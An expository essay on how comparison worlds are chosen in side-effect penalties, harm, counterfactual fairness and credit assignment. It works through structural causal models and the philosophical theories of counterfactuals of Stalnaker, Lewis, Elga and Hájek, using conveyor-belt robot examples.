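# Choosing the comparison world in side-effect penalties, harm definitions, counterfactual fairness and credit assignment

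## Four questions that need a comparison world

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had gone differently. People rely on counterfactuals when they say that an action had a side effect, that it harmed someone, that a decision treated a person unfairly, or that one member of a team deserves the credit for a result. Each of these judgements compares what happened with a course of events that didn't happen, called the comparison world or baseline. Nobody can observe the comparison world, so people have to construct it, and there is usually more than one reasonable way to do so. Machine learning researchers have had to define it in formulas because they want robots that leave their surroundings alone, treatment recommendations that avoid harm, fair insurance prices and sensible rewards for teams of learning programs.

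One example can illustrate all four judgements. A vase on a conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end, and a robot takes it off the belt and puts it on the floor. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a grid-based simulation of this scene, with a reward for rescuing the vase, to test ways of discouraging side effects.

What did the robot change? When it was switched on, the vase was whole and on the belt. The vase is now whole and on the floor, so compared with the start, the robot only moved the vase. If the robot had stood still from the start, the vase would now be broken, so compared with that world, the robot kept the vase whole. We could also look only at the robot's latest action, which was to wait beside the vase. The room would look the same if the robot had been off for that moment, so on this comparison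 it changed nothing.

It is just as unclear whether the robot harmed anyone. Suppose the vase belongs to Ann and was worth 100 dollars, but the robot chipped the rim while setting it down, reducing its value to 80. The robot left Ann 80 dollars better off than if it had stood still, but 20 dollars worse off than if it had lifted the vase carefully. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) point to the same ambiguity in medicine, where a placebo is the intuitive comparison for a drug, but standard clinical practice is the natural one for a negligent decision. They call the action used for comparison a default action.

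On another day the belt carries two vases, Ben's pale one and Carla's dark one. The robot's camera detects pale glazes but misses dark ones, so Ben's vase survives and Carla's breaks. Carla comes from a community whose potters favour dark glazes. Did the robot treat the two owners alike? If Carla had been born into Ben's community but owned the same dark vase, it would still have broken, so her community seems to have made no difference. But if she had been born there, she would probably have owned a pale vase, and the robot would have saved it. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call a decision fair to an individual if it is the same in the actual world and in a world where that person belonged to a different demographic group. They hold constant only what group membership does not cause, so the glaze changes along with the community and the robot fails their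 test.

The credit question involves a second robot, which stands near the end of the belt and catches any vase that gets that far. The first robot lifts the vase early, so the second never moves and the vase survives. If we remove the first robot's action and let everything else respond, the second robot catches the vase, and the first gets no credit. If we remove the same action but keep the second robot motionless, as it actually was, the vase breaks, and the first robot gets all the credit. Philosophers call it preemption when one cause produces an outcome that a second, waiting cause would otherwise have produced. Engineers who train teams of programs still need a number for each program's contribution. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999) includes one scheme in which each agent receives the team's reward minus the reward the team would have had with that agent's action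 clamped to a fixed value.

### What every comparison has to settle

These answers diverge because the comparisons behind them differ in a few identifiable places. Whoever builds a comparison world has to decide what to alter. For Ann it was the robot's action, with standing still and a careful lift as the candidates; for Carla it was the community she was born into. The builder also has to decide when the two worlds part. They can part when the robot is switched on or a single step ago, and the difference is large if the robot has been busy in between. (Comparing the room with its own earlier state avoids running a second history altogether, at the price of charging to the robot everything the belt did in the meantime.)

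The comparison world must also hold some things fixed, such as Carla's dark glaze or the second robot's stillness, and fixing them can reverse the verdict. Everything else needs a rule for how it continues. The belt keeps moving, and the second robot follows its program if it isn't held still. The first robot could either resume its usual work after the comparison world departs from the actual one or stay idle for good.

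The remaining choice is the deviation measure, the standard for comparing the outcomes. It could count any difference, including the vase's new position, or only differences in money, or only losses. Richens and colleagues count only losses when they measure harm. Their formula takes the larger of zero and the shortfall in utility, a number representing how good an outcome is for the person concerned. Ann's harm is therefore 20 compared with the careful lift and 0 compared with standing still, where her gain of 80 counts as benefit.

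Philosophers have mostly treated these choices together by asking which possible world is closest to the actual one under some similarity ordering. Computer scientists more often write equations for how the actual world works and then change one of them.

### Structural causal models

The equations make up a structural causal model. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026), in *Causal Inference*, list structural equation models among the three major frameworks for causal questions, beside potential outcomes and directed acyclic graphs. The definition that von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl has three parts. There is a set U of background variables, whose values come from outside the model. There is a set V of variables that the model itself explains. And there is a set F of functions, one for each explained variable:

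Vᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here PAᵢ stands for the "parents" of Vᵢ, the explained variables that directly cause it, and Uᵢ stands for the background factors that affect it. The sign := means that the causes on the right determine the value on the left, so the equation can't be reversed as it could in algebra. If the model has no causal loops, a full list of background values determines every other variable, so one such list can represent a single person or situation.

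An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. This differs from learning that X equals x. Someone who finds the robot standing still may suspect a flat battery and expect other signs of one, while someone who holds the robot still by hand learns nothing about the battery. Kusner and colleagues define fairness in models of this type. Richens and colleagues define harm in them, as does *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), so the fairness and harm definitions share most of their formal tools.

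Computing a counterfactual takes three steps, which the literature calls abduction, action and prediction. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, illustrate them with a student named Joe. X is the time a student spends in an after-school program, H the amount of homework and Y the exam score, each in standard deviations above the average. The model is

X = U₁,  H = 0.5X + U₂,  Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U₃

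Joe has X = 0.5, H = 1 and Y = 1.5. What would he have scored if he had done twice the homework?

1. Abduction works out the background factors from what was observed. U₁ is 0.5. U₂ is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and U₃ is 1.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.75. So Joe does more homework than his time in the program would predict, and he scores higher than his program time and homework together would predict.
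2. Action replaces the equation for H with H = 2.
3. Prediction solves the altered model with Joe's own background factors. Y comes to 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.75 = 1.9.

Joe would have scored 1.9 instead of 1.5. His time in the program stays at 0.5, because in this model homework does not cause attendance, and changing a variable affects only the variables downstream of it.

The first step separates a counterfactual from an ordinary forecast. If a school made every student do homework at level 2, the average score in this model would be 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, since X and U₃ average zero. Joe's figure is much higher because his actual result carries information about him. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, describes the steps in terms of time, as explaining the past in light of the evidence, changing history as little as the supposition requires, and predicting the future from there.

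Joe's case is tidy in that the observations pin down every background factor. The two robots show what happens when they do not. Let A be 1 if the first robot lifts the vase, B be 1 if the second robot catches it, and V be 1 if the vase survives:

A = U₁,  B = (1 − A) × U₂,  V = A + B

U₂ is 1 if the second robot works and 0 if it does not. The observations are A = 1, B = 0 and V = 1. Abduction gives U₁ = 1 but does not determine U₂, because the second robot would have stayed still whether or not it worked. Suppose maintenance records show that it has a 90 percent chance of working, whatever the first robot does. Setting A to 0 then makes V equal to U₂, so the vase would have survived with probability 0.9, and the first robot raised that probability by only 0.1. Setting both A and B to 0 makes V equal to 0, so the first robot's contribution rises to 1. Both calculations are correct, but they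 intervene on different variables, and the mathematics does not determine which intervention is the right one for measuring credit.

The numbers also depend on the model. If the second robot works only half the time, the contribution rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and nothing anyone saw on the belt that day could distinguish the two cases. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that the three-step procedure defines counterfactuals in a structural causal model, and that the answers depend strongly on the model's details, including how the background factors enter it.

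### Agents, rewards and penalties

Much of the work on side effects and on credit concerns reinforcement learning, a class of methods for training a program to make a sequence of decisions. The program is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the two as interacting in discrete time steps. At each step the agent receives the state, a description of its situation, and selects an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. In the conveyor belt example, the state would record where the robot and the vase are and whether the vase is whole, and the actions would be moves to neighbouring squares. The reward would arrive when the vase leaves the belt.

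A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives either a fixed action for each state or a probability for each action available in that state. The goal of training is a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards from now on. Designers often multiply a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps ahead counts as about 0.86.

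If the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, the whole arrangement is a Markov decision process. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also writes the environment's next state as a function of its present state, the action and a random noise term,

sₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ, εₜ)

and notes that this form is a structural equation model. The noise terms are the background factors, and swapping one action for another is an intervention. To replay an episode with a different action, one keeps the noise and recomputes the states that follow. Transition probabilities alone would not be enough for this, since they leave open how the same piece of luck would have played out after the other action.

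The replay most often uses the no-op, which Krakovna and colleagues define as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. The belt and any other robots still move during a no-op.

With these terms one can write down the general form of a side-effect penalty. At each step the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

The first term is the reward for the task. The state s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the penalty per unit of deviation. Krakovna and colleagues explain the role of β with two tasks. A robot that has to cross a room could save a little time by walking through a vase, and a robot that has to make an omelette must break eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would protect the vase but rule out the omelette, however large the reward for it, whereas a penalty can protect the vase and still allow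 the omelette. Suppose the shortcut is worth 2 points, the omelette is worth 50, and breaking either the vase or the eggs counts as a deviation of 1. For any β between 2 and 50, the robot walks around the vase and still makes the omelette. With a lower β it would break the vase, and with a higher one it wouldn't make the omelette.

The formula doesn't specify the baseline state s′. In the conveyor belt example, let d be 1 when the vase is whole in one of the actual and baseline states and broken in the other, and 0 otherwise. If s′ is the room at the moment the robot was switched on, when the vase was whole, the robot keeps its full reward for the rescue. If s′ is the room as it would be if the robot had stood still throughout, the robot loses β at every step from the moment the vase would have broken, because the actual vase is whole and the baseline vase is broken.

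## How philosophers pick the nearest world

Ordinary counterfactuals leave a gap, much like the missing baseline in the penalty formula. "If I had struck the match, it would have lit" doesn't specify whether the match was dry. Since the late 1960s, most philosophers have filled the gap with possible worlds, which are fully detailed ways things could have been. They call a possible world where a supposition A is true an A-world, and look for the A-worlds nearest to ours.

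### One nearest world, or several

Robert Stalnaker's *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968) starts from Frank Ramsey's suggestion about how people decide whether to believe a sentence of the form "if A, then C". They add A to their beliefs for the sake of argument, adjust their other beliefs until they are all consistent, and then check whether C is true. Stalnaker replaced the stock of beliefs with a world. On his account, "if A, then C" is true when C is true in a world where A holds and that otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one.

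Formally, a selection function f takes the supposition A and a starting world w and returns one world, f(A, w). The conditional is true at w if C is true at f(A, w). Stalnaker put four conditions on f:

1. A is true in the selected world.
2. If A is possible, the selected world is a possible one. (For an impossible A, the function returns an "absurd world" where everything is true.)
3. If A is already true at w, the function returns w itself.
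4. If B is true in the world selected for B′, and B′ is true in the world selected for B, the two selected worlds are the same.

Together these conditions put the selected worlds in a single order, with w first. They don't determine which order, and Stalnaker treated that as a practical matter that depends on context. Even so, the ordering explains why a true conditional can become false when we add a supposition. A dry match would light if someone struck it, but it doesn't follow that it would light if someone had soaked it overnight and then struck it. The nearest world where someone strikes the match is one where it is dry, so supposing that it was also soaked selects a different world.

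David Lewis, in a 1973 essay reprinted in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, accepted most of this but denied that there is always exactly one nearest world. Suppose the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, had been compatriots. A world where both are French and a world where both are Italian may be equally near. Stalnaker's function has to select one of these worlds, but Lewis counted both. On his account, "they would both have been French" and "they would both have been Italian" are false, while "they would both have been French or both Italian" is true.

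There may also be no nearest world at all. Suppose Lewis had been over 7 feet tall. A world where he is 7 feet and half an inch seems nearer than one where he is 7 feet 1 inch, a world with a quarter of an inch is nearer still, and the series never ends. Lewis therefore avoided the word "nearest" in his final definition:

"If A, then C" is true if some world where A and C are both true is nearer to the actual world than any world where A is true and C is false.

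(If A is impossible, the counterfactual counts as true by default.)

Alan Hájek's *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025) shows that the height example also causes trouble for Lewis himself. Suppose worlds are nearer the closer Lewis is to his actual height. Then if he had been over 7 feet tall, he would have been less than an inch over, less than half an inch over, less than a third of an inch over, and so on for every fraction. Together, these leave no height he could have had. Changing the supposition to "at least 7 feet" removes the contradiction, but implies that he would have been exactly 7 feet tall, to infinitely many decimal places. Hájek concludes that Lewis should have granted that there are always some nearest worlds. Lewis would then differ from Stalnaker only in allowing ties.

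Philosophers still disagree about ties. Stalnaker later allowed the choice between tied worlds to be arbitrary, and called a counterfactual indeterminate if its truth depends on that choice. This preserves the principle that for any possible A, either "if A, then C" or "if A, then not C" is true. In *Talking About Worlds*, Mandelkern (2018) defends the principle by looking at how confident people are in conditionals. Confidence might matter because most people would say there is a one-half chance that an untossed fair coin would have landed heads if it had been tossed. That answer is strange if the counterfactual is plainly false, as it is on Lewis's account.

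### Nixon and the button

Neither definition is much use without an account of what makes one world nearer than another. Kit Fine raised this problem in a 1975 review of Lewis's book *Counterfactuals*. If President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust, or at least we can imagine circumstances in which that is true. But no holocaust happened, so a world where Nixon presses the button and the signal fails is much more like ours than one where a holocaust follows. If nearness means resemblance, Lewis seems committed to saying that nothing much would have happened.

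Lewis (1979) replied in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* that the kind of similarity used to judge counterfactuals need not be the kind people use in offhand comparisons. He also thought it could vary with context. For example, if Caesar had commanded in Korea, he might have used the atom bomb or catapults, depending on which facts about Caesar the speaker wants to hold fixed. Lewis proposed starting with counterfactuals that are clearly true and asking what kind of similarity would make them true.

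For the Nixon case he assumed a world with deterministic laws, where two histories that both obey the laws are either alike at all times or alike at none. The button works, the launch is automatic and nobody can stop it. He then compared several worlds where Nixon presses the button. Some of them contain what Lewis called a miracle, an event that breaks the laws of the actual world. They are easier to keep apart with names:

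- In the war world, history is exactly as it was until shortly before the press. Then a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, which is a tiny miracle. He presses the button, the laws take their course and the missiles launch.
- In the lawful world there is no miracle. Because the laws are deterministic, this world has to differ from ours at every moment, including the remote past.
- The fizzle world begins like the war world, but a second tiny miracle makes the signal vanish on its way to the rockets. There is no war. Nixon's fingerprint is still on the button, though, the click is on tape, the wire is slightly warm, and light carrying his image is travelling into space.
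- The cover-up world also begins like the war world. After the press, an enormous miracle stops the signal and removes every trace, down to Nixon's memories and the light. From then on this world matches ours exactly.

The war world has to come out nearest if Fine's counterfactual is to be true. Lewis got this result with four considerations, ranked from most to least important:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied violations of law.
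2. Make the region of space and time where the facts match perfectly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters people care about greatly.

| World | Big miracle | Perfect match with actual history | Small miracles |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | No | Until shortly before the press | One |
| Lawful | No | Never | None |
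| Fizzle | No | Until shortly before the press | Two |
| Cover-up | Yes | Before the press, and again soon after | One |

The war world is closer to ours than the lawful world because sharing our whole past outweighs one tiny miracle. It is also closer than the fizzle world, which ties with it on big miracles and perfect match but needs an extra small miracle. The fizzle world's peaceful future matches ours only approximately, and approximate similarity is the last criterion. The cover-up world has more perfect match than any of the others, but its big miracle rules it out before perfect match is considered.

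Lewis defined the ranking without reference to past or future. He wanted to explain why the future depends on the present while the past does not. His explanation was that, in worlds like ours, one small change is enough to depart from actual history, but returning to it exactly would require removing a huge number of traces. Any event leaves so many traces that, given the laws of nature, many separate combinations of them would each be enough to establish that it happened. Earlier conditions rarely determine an event in so many separate ways.

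### The simpler rule that Lewis turned down

A much simpler rule, which Lewis called Analysis 1, would also pick the war world. It applies to suppositions about a particular time. The relevant worlds match actual history exactly until a short transition period before that time, depart from it during the transition no more than A requires, and obey the actual laws afterwards. The counterfactual is true if C holds in all of them.

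The transition prevents absurd jumps. Suppose a match lay a foot from the striking surface until the moment we imagine someone striking it. Without a transition, the match would have to cross that foot instantly. So the rule allows the immediate past to change a little, although there may be no fact about exactly how.

Lewis agreed that Analysis 1 gives the right answers across a wide range of everyday cases, but he still rejected it as a general theory. It is too narrow, since "if kangaroos had no tails" and "if gravity went by the inverse cube of distance" are not about any particular time. It is also too rigid, since it rules out by definition any dependence of the more distant past on the present. Kment (2006), in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, illustrates the problem with a time machine. A traveller sets the dial to 1600 and arrives in that year. It seems right to say that he would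 have arrived in 1500 if he had set the dial to 1500, and this is a claim about how the past depends on a later choice. Lewis didn't want a definition to settle whether such a thing is possible. (He set aside a different kind of exception, in which people reason from a changed present to a changed past, as when they conclude that proud Jim would have asked Jack for help only if the two had not quarrelled.)

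These objections matter much less for questions about particular actions at known times, in a world without time travel, than for a single theory of all counterfactuals. For such questions, the ranking was meant to give the same answers as Analysis 1 and to explain more deeply why they are right.

### An egg that nobody cracked

The explanation assumes that only a big miracle can bring a changed history back to the actual one. Adam Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that this is false for many everyday processes. In his example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 the egg is cooked. If she hadn't cracked it, there would have been no cooked egg in the pan at 8:05. Elga argues in four steps that Lewis's ranking doesn't give this result.

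1. Start from the exact state of the world at 8:05 and run the laws backwards. The egg uncooks, vibrations in the pan and the air converge on it, and they throw it up into its shell. All of this is lawful, but it takes fantastically precise coordination among the molecules.
2. Very few arrangements of molecules have this kind of coordination. Among all the states that look like a cooked egg in a pan, those that would lead back into a shell occupy a minute part of the space of possibilities, scattered through it in tiny specks and thin strands. Almost every neighbouring state lacks the coordination.
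3. Now shift a few molecules in the pan at 8:05 and run the laws backwards again. The shifted molecules knock their neighbours off course, the disturbance spreads, and the converging waves never form. The egg simply stays in the pan.
4. The result is a world where Gretta never cracked the egg. From 8:05 onward it matches the actual world perfectly, and it contains only one small miracle.

Lewis assumed that if Gretta never cracked the egg, there would be no traces of the cracking just before the miracle, so the miracle would have to create them all. In Elga's world, the misleading traces already exist by then. The cooked egg formed through a lawful process that runs in reverse. Schaffer (2004), in *Counterfactuals, causal independence and conceptual circularity*, describes this process as slime that "unrots" into an egg and then warms up.

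So two worlds each contain one small miracle, one sharing our past and the other our future, and the ranking doesn't favor the first. Lewis had ended his paper by regretting that he could not connect his asymmetries with entropy, a measure of disorder that tends to rise over time, and Elga's objection is based on entropy. Schaffer reports that Lewis acknowledged the case and considered revisions but, as far as Schaffer knows, never settled on one. Analysis 1 avoids the problem because it requires a match with our past, which Elga's world lacks.

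### Morgenbesser's coin

Another case comes from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Yael Loewenstein, in *Morgenbesser's Coin*, describes a machine that tosses a coin by firing a single photon towards two slits. The photon's path is truly random, with a one-half chance of each slit. A man named Lucky bets on tails, his bet doesn't affect the machine, and the coin lands heads. Most people immediately say that he would have won if he had bet on heads.

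Lewis's ranking doesn't give that answer. In one world where Lucky bets on heads, the coin lands heads, as it actually did. In another, it lands tails and he loses, as he actually did. Both worlds need the same small miracle to change his bet, and both stop matching the actual world perfectly at that point. Each preserves one later fact, and we can fill in the story so that neither fact has wider consequences than the other. Lewis knew of the coin case in 1979. He remarked that cases differ on whether approximate similarity should count, and that he would like to know why.

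Schaffer proposes counting a match only in the parts of the world that are causally independent of the supposition. The toss doesn't depend on the bet, so keeping heads makes a world nearer. Keeping Lucky's loss doesn't, because whether he wins depends on the bet. The same change also handles the earlier cases, which is a good reason to take it seriously. Whether there is a war depends on whether Nixon presses the button, so a peaceful future doesn't make the fizzle world nearer. Sharing our future doesn't make the world with the uncracked egg nearer either.

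The amendment makes it hard for Lewis to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals, as he wanted to, because counterfactuals would then already depend on facts about causation. Schaffer argues that this circularity is harmless. Kment suggests a related test, on which a fact shared by two worlds counts toward their similarity only if it has the same explanation in both. The absence of war fails this test, since in our world there is no war because nobody pressed the button, and in the fizzle world there is none because a signal vanished.

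Structural causal models also give the popular answer about the coin. Abduction recovers the random factor that produced heads, and the intervention changes only the bet, so Lucky wins. Anyone who uses such a model accepts the reliance on causal relations that troubled Lewis, because those relations are part of the model from the start.

Loewenstein thinks the popular answer is wrong. If we go back to just before the bet, change it, and let events unfold, the coin might not land heads again, because the toss is random. On this view, people feel sure of heads because they have little experience of truly random events, and in a deterministic world the coin would have landed the same way. Loewenstein adds a variant in which Lucky, instead of a woman named Susan, presses the button that starts the machine. The toss now depends on the supposition, so on the causal independence proposal its actual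 result no longer counts. But the chance of heads is one half whoever presses the button. Loewenstein finds no good reason why changing the person should decide whether the result counts, and calls the exclusion ad hoc.

The two sides disagree about whether to hold luck fixed. If the prize was 10 dollars, Lucky's choice cost him 10 dollars if the luck is held fixed, and an even chance of 10 dollars if the luck is drawn again. Loewenstein points out that if the popular answer is false, any causal-model theory of counterfactuals that makes it true faces a counterexample.

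### Chances in place of similarity

Hájek would give up nearest worlds altogether. Part of his case concerns similarity. Suppose that nobody in some group clicked their fingers last year, counting the midnight at its end as part of the year. Lewis's ranking favours worlds that match actual history perfectly for as long as possible, so if they had all clicked at some time that year, they would all have done so at the stroke of midnight. Now suppose that a radioactive atom did not decay last year. By the same reasoning, if it had decayed during the year, it would have done so in the last second. But that is the least probable second, because the chance of decay is highest at the start of the year and falls from then on.

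A defender could answer that a lot of perfect match is enough and that more is no improvement. Hájek notes that Lewis himself spoke of "a lot" of match earlier in the same paper. This answer would deal with the finger clicks. But Hájek also objects to looking only at the nearest worlds, whatever "near" means. Consider "if we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy". For people who are much more likely to visit Rome, the nearest worlds are all Rome worlds, so the sentence comes out true. Nearly everyone Hájek asked called it false. Most also rejected a version without "or", about a great ancient city on a river whose name begins with "Ti", which fits both Rome on the Tiber and Baghdad on the Tigris. Some philosophers explain such reactions by how people use language in conversation. If they are right, the sentence could be true even though it sounds false, and Hájek's objection depends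 on its being false.

Hájek also argues that the logical successes of the similarity approach are not evidence for similarity in particular. The structure of an ordering is what blocks the inference from the dry match to the soaked one, so ordering worlds by dissimilarity and considering only the most dissimilar ones would block it equally well.

Chancy laws cause further trouble, because the signal from Nixon's button might then fizzle without any miracle. Lewis responded in 1986 by counting "quasi-miracles" against a world, meaning lawful coincidences so remarkable that the outcomes seem coordinated. Hájek objects that this brings back the gambler's fallacy. Suppose 20 heads in a row would be a quasi-miracle and 19 would not. Then Lewis's account implies that if a fair coin had landed heads 19 times in a row, it would have landed tails on the next toss, even though earlier tosses don't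 affect later ones.

His replacement uses conditional chance, the objective probability of C given A:

"If A, then C" is true if chₜ(C | A) = 1

Here t is a fork time, shortly but not too shortly before the time of A, when things could still have gone either way. The atom's decay in the last second has a tiny conditional chance, so the counterfactual that it would have decayed then is false, but it is true that an earlier decay would have been more likely than a later one. The fork time plays much the same role as the transition period in Analysis 1, and Hájek accepts that it is somewhat vague. He says every theory has to explain how the imagined history diverges from the actual one.

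One obvious objection is that almost no everyday counterfactual passes this test. For example, "if someone had let go of the cup, it would have fallen" is false by this test, because a small chance of a freak updraft or a quick hand puts the conditional chance of its falling slightly below 1. Hájek accepts this, but thinks such sentences are close enough to the truth for most purposes, like the statement that France is hexagonal.

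Hannes Leitgeb, who also bases counterfactuals on chance, avoids the result by requiring only a very high chance. But a fixed threshold below 1 creates another problem. Suppose the organizers cancel a lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket would have had a 0.999 chance of losing. With a threshold of 0.99, it is true of each ticket that it would have lost, but false that they all would have. Hájek's stricter rule avoids this mismatch, because outcomes that each have a conditional chance of 1 also have a joint chance of 1.

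Mandelkern's appeal to confidence also applies to Hájek's rule. Under that rule, it is false that an untossed fair coin would have landed heads if tossed, so someone who accepts the rule should have no confidence in that sentence. Hájek can say that people who give the familiar answer of one half have a different sentence in mind, "if someone had tossed the coin, it is 50 percent probable that it would have landed heads", which his theory makes true. He has to treat Lucky's bet the same way. Before the toss, a bet on heads had a one-half chance of winning, so it is false that Lucky would have won if he had bet on heads, and true only that he would have had an even chance.

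## Changing one cause or changing the history behind it

A causal model can pick out a nearest world without ranking any worlds by similarity. Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, illustrates this with a forest fire. Lightning struck, an arsonist dropped a match, and the forest burned. To find what would have happened without the match, we set the match variable M to 0, leave the lightning variable L at 1 and recompute the fire variable F. If either source can start a fire alone, the equation is F = max(L, M), and the forest still burns. If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is F = min(L, M), and there is no fire. The facts and the supposition are the same in both cases, so the equation determines whether the nearest world without a match contains a fire.

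An intervention is much like the small miracle in Lewis's war world. The arsonist still has all his reasons for dropping the match, and nothing in the model explains why he doesn't. Pearl offered interventions as a replacement for Lewis's miracles and called them "principled minisurgeries", a phrase von Kügelgen and colleagues quote. The past stays fixed because it isn't downstream of M, so Lewis's ranked considerations aren't needed.

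### Where interventions and nearest worlds disagree

Halpern proved that for every model without causal loops, there is a set of worlds with a closeness ordering that makes the same counterfactuals true. Conversely, a closeness ordering has a matching causal model if the variables can be arranged so that setting a later one never changes an earlier one. Such orderings always give exactly one nearest world, an assumption Stalnaker made and Lewis rejected.

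Closeness orderings in general allow patterns of counterfactuals that no causal model can produce if its equations always have exactly one solution. Halpern's example amounts to three switches that are all off. In the nearest world where the first switch is on, the other two are off, and in the next nearest, all three are on. So if the first switch were on, the other two would be off, but if the first and either of the others were on, all three would be on. Halpern also found that some causal models with loops, whose equations still have exactly one solution, break a rule that every closeness ordering obeys.

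The match also holds only for simple suppositions. For example, "if he had chosen a different running mate or spent his campaign money more wisely" doesn't specify which variable to set. *Interventionist counterfactuals* (Briggs, 2012) extends the method to suppositions like this one and to counterfactuals inside other counterfactuals. In the extended language, modus ponens, the rule for inferring C from A and "if A, then C", fails.

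In Pearl's firing squad example, a captain signals, riflemen A and B both shoot, and the prisoner dies. Consider the sentence "if A had shot, then if the captain had not signalled, the prisoner would have died". The first supposition directly sets A to shoot, which cuts the link between the signal and his shot. In this altered model, A shoots and the prisoner dies whatever the captain does, so the sentence is true. But although A did in fact shoot, it doesn't follow that the prisoner would have died without a signal, because in the original model neither man would have fired.

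On the accounts of Stalnaker and Lewis, supposing something that is already true changes nothing, because no world is nearer to ours than our own. *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds* explores giving up the nearness reading for this reason. This also matters for credit assignment, because holding the second robot still by hand cut its link to the first, even though the second robot didn't move in the actual world either.

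### Jim asks Jack for help

An intervention changes an action but leaves the history behind it alone, whereas people sometimes prefer to imagine a different history. Lewis borrowed an example from the philosopher P. B. Downing. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If we keep the quarrel fixed and suppose that Jim asks Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after such a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help.

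Let Q be 1 if they quarrelled, A be 1 if Jim asks and H be 1 if Jack helps:

Q = U,  A = 1 − Q,  H = A × (1 − Q)

In the actual world, U = 1, so Q = 1, A = 0 and H = 0. There are two ways to suppose that A = 1.

- Intervention replaces the second equation with A = 1 and keeps U at 1. The quarrel still happened, so H = 1 × 0 = 0, and Jack refuses.
- Backtracking keeps all three equations. Jim asks only if Q = 0, so U must be 0. Then H = 1 × 1 = 1, and Jack helps.

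Lewis accepted both answers, each in its own context, but regarded the first as standard. He noticed that English speakers often mark the second with a phrase like "would have to have been". He also asked whether Jim loses anything through his pride. He doesn't, because asking would have been useless. If we used the backtracking answer here, we would blame Jim's silence for a loss that was due to the quarrel. Questions about harm and credit are usually of this kind, since they are about the difference the action itself made.

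### Weighing one history against another

Only one history leads Jim to ask in this small model. Usually there are several, and von Kügelgen and colleagues give a general method for weighing them. It adds one ingredient to a causal model, the backtracking conditional P_B(U* | U). For each list of actual background values U, this gives a probability to every alternative list U*, typically a higher one to lists closer to the actual values. The calculation again has three steps:

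1. Cross-world abduction considers pairs of an actual background u and an alternative u*, each with weight P(u) × P_B(u* | u). It discards pairs where u doesn't produce the observed facts or u* doesn't produce the supposition, and rescales the rest to sum to 1.
2. Marginalisation adds up the weights over the actual backgrounds, which leaves a probability for each alternative background.
3. Prediction runs the original equations on those alternatives.

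To try this on Jim, let S be 1 if he swallows his pride, with S set by its own background factor, and let A = max(1 − Q, S). They quarrelled and he didn't ask, so Q = 1 and S = 0. Suppose P_B changes each factor independently, removing the quarrel with probability 0.10 and Jim's pride with probability 0.02. Three histories lead him to ask:

| Alternative history | Weight | Jack helps? |
|---|---|---|
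| No quarrel, Jim still proud | 0.10 × 0.98 = 0.098 | Yes |
| No quarrel, Jim swallows his pride | 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002 | Yes |
| Quarrel, Jim swallows his pride | 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018 | No |

The weights sum to 0.118, so Jack would have helped with probability 0.100 / 0.118, or about 85 percent. If we swap the two probabilities, so that the quarrel is harder to remove than the pride, the chance that he would have helped falls to 17 percent.

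We can't determine from that day's events which figure is right. P_B now contains the judgement of similarity that Lewis put in his ranking of worlds. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) base fairness criteria on backtracking in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, and they call P_B a similarity measure. De Aguas and Jullum (2026) point out in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* that we can learn about the actual background from observations, but generally not how to pair it with an alternative one. They recommend checking how much the answer changes with P_B.

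They also let the modeller choose which background factors may vary. Jack is certain to help if only the quarrel may vary, but certain to refuse, as he did under the intervention, if only Jim's pride may vary. The dispute about Lucky's bet can take the same form, because P_B can either keep the photon's actual path or draw it again.

If we intervene to double Joe's homework, his program time stays at 0.5 and his score is 1.9. Under backtracking, the extra homework must come from more program time, a higher U₂ (the homework that program time doesn't explain), or both. Program time also improves scores directly, so Joe's score is higher when program time accounts for more of the extra homework. Suppose P_B is a bell curve around Joe's actual background values, with the same variance for each. His expected program time rises to 0.9 and his expected score to 2.18. If we make the variance for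 program time four times as large, they rise to 1.5 and 2.6. If program time accounts for all the extra homework, his score reaches 3.3.

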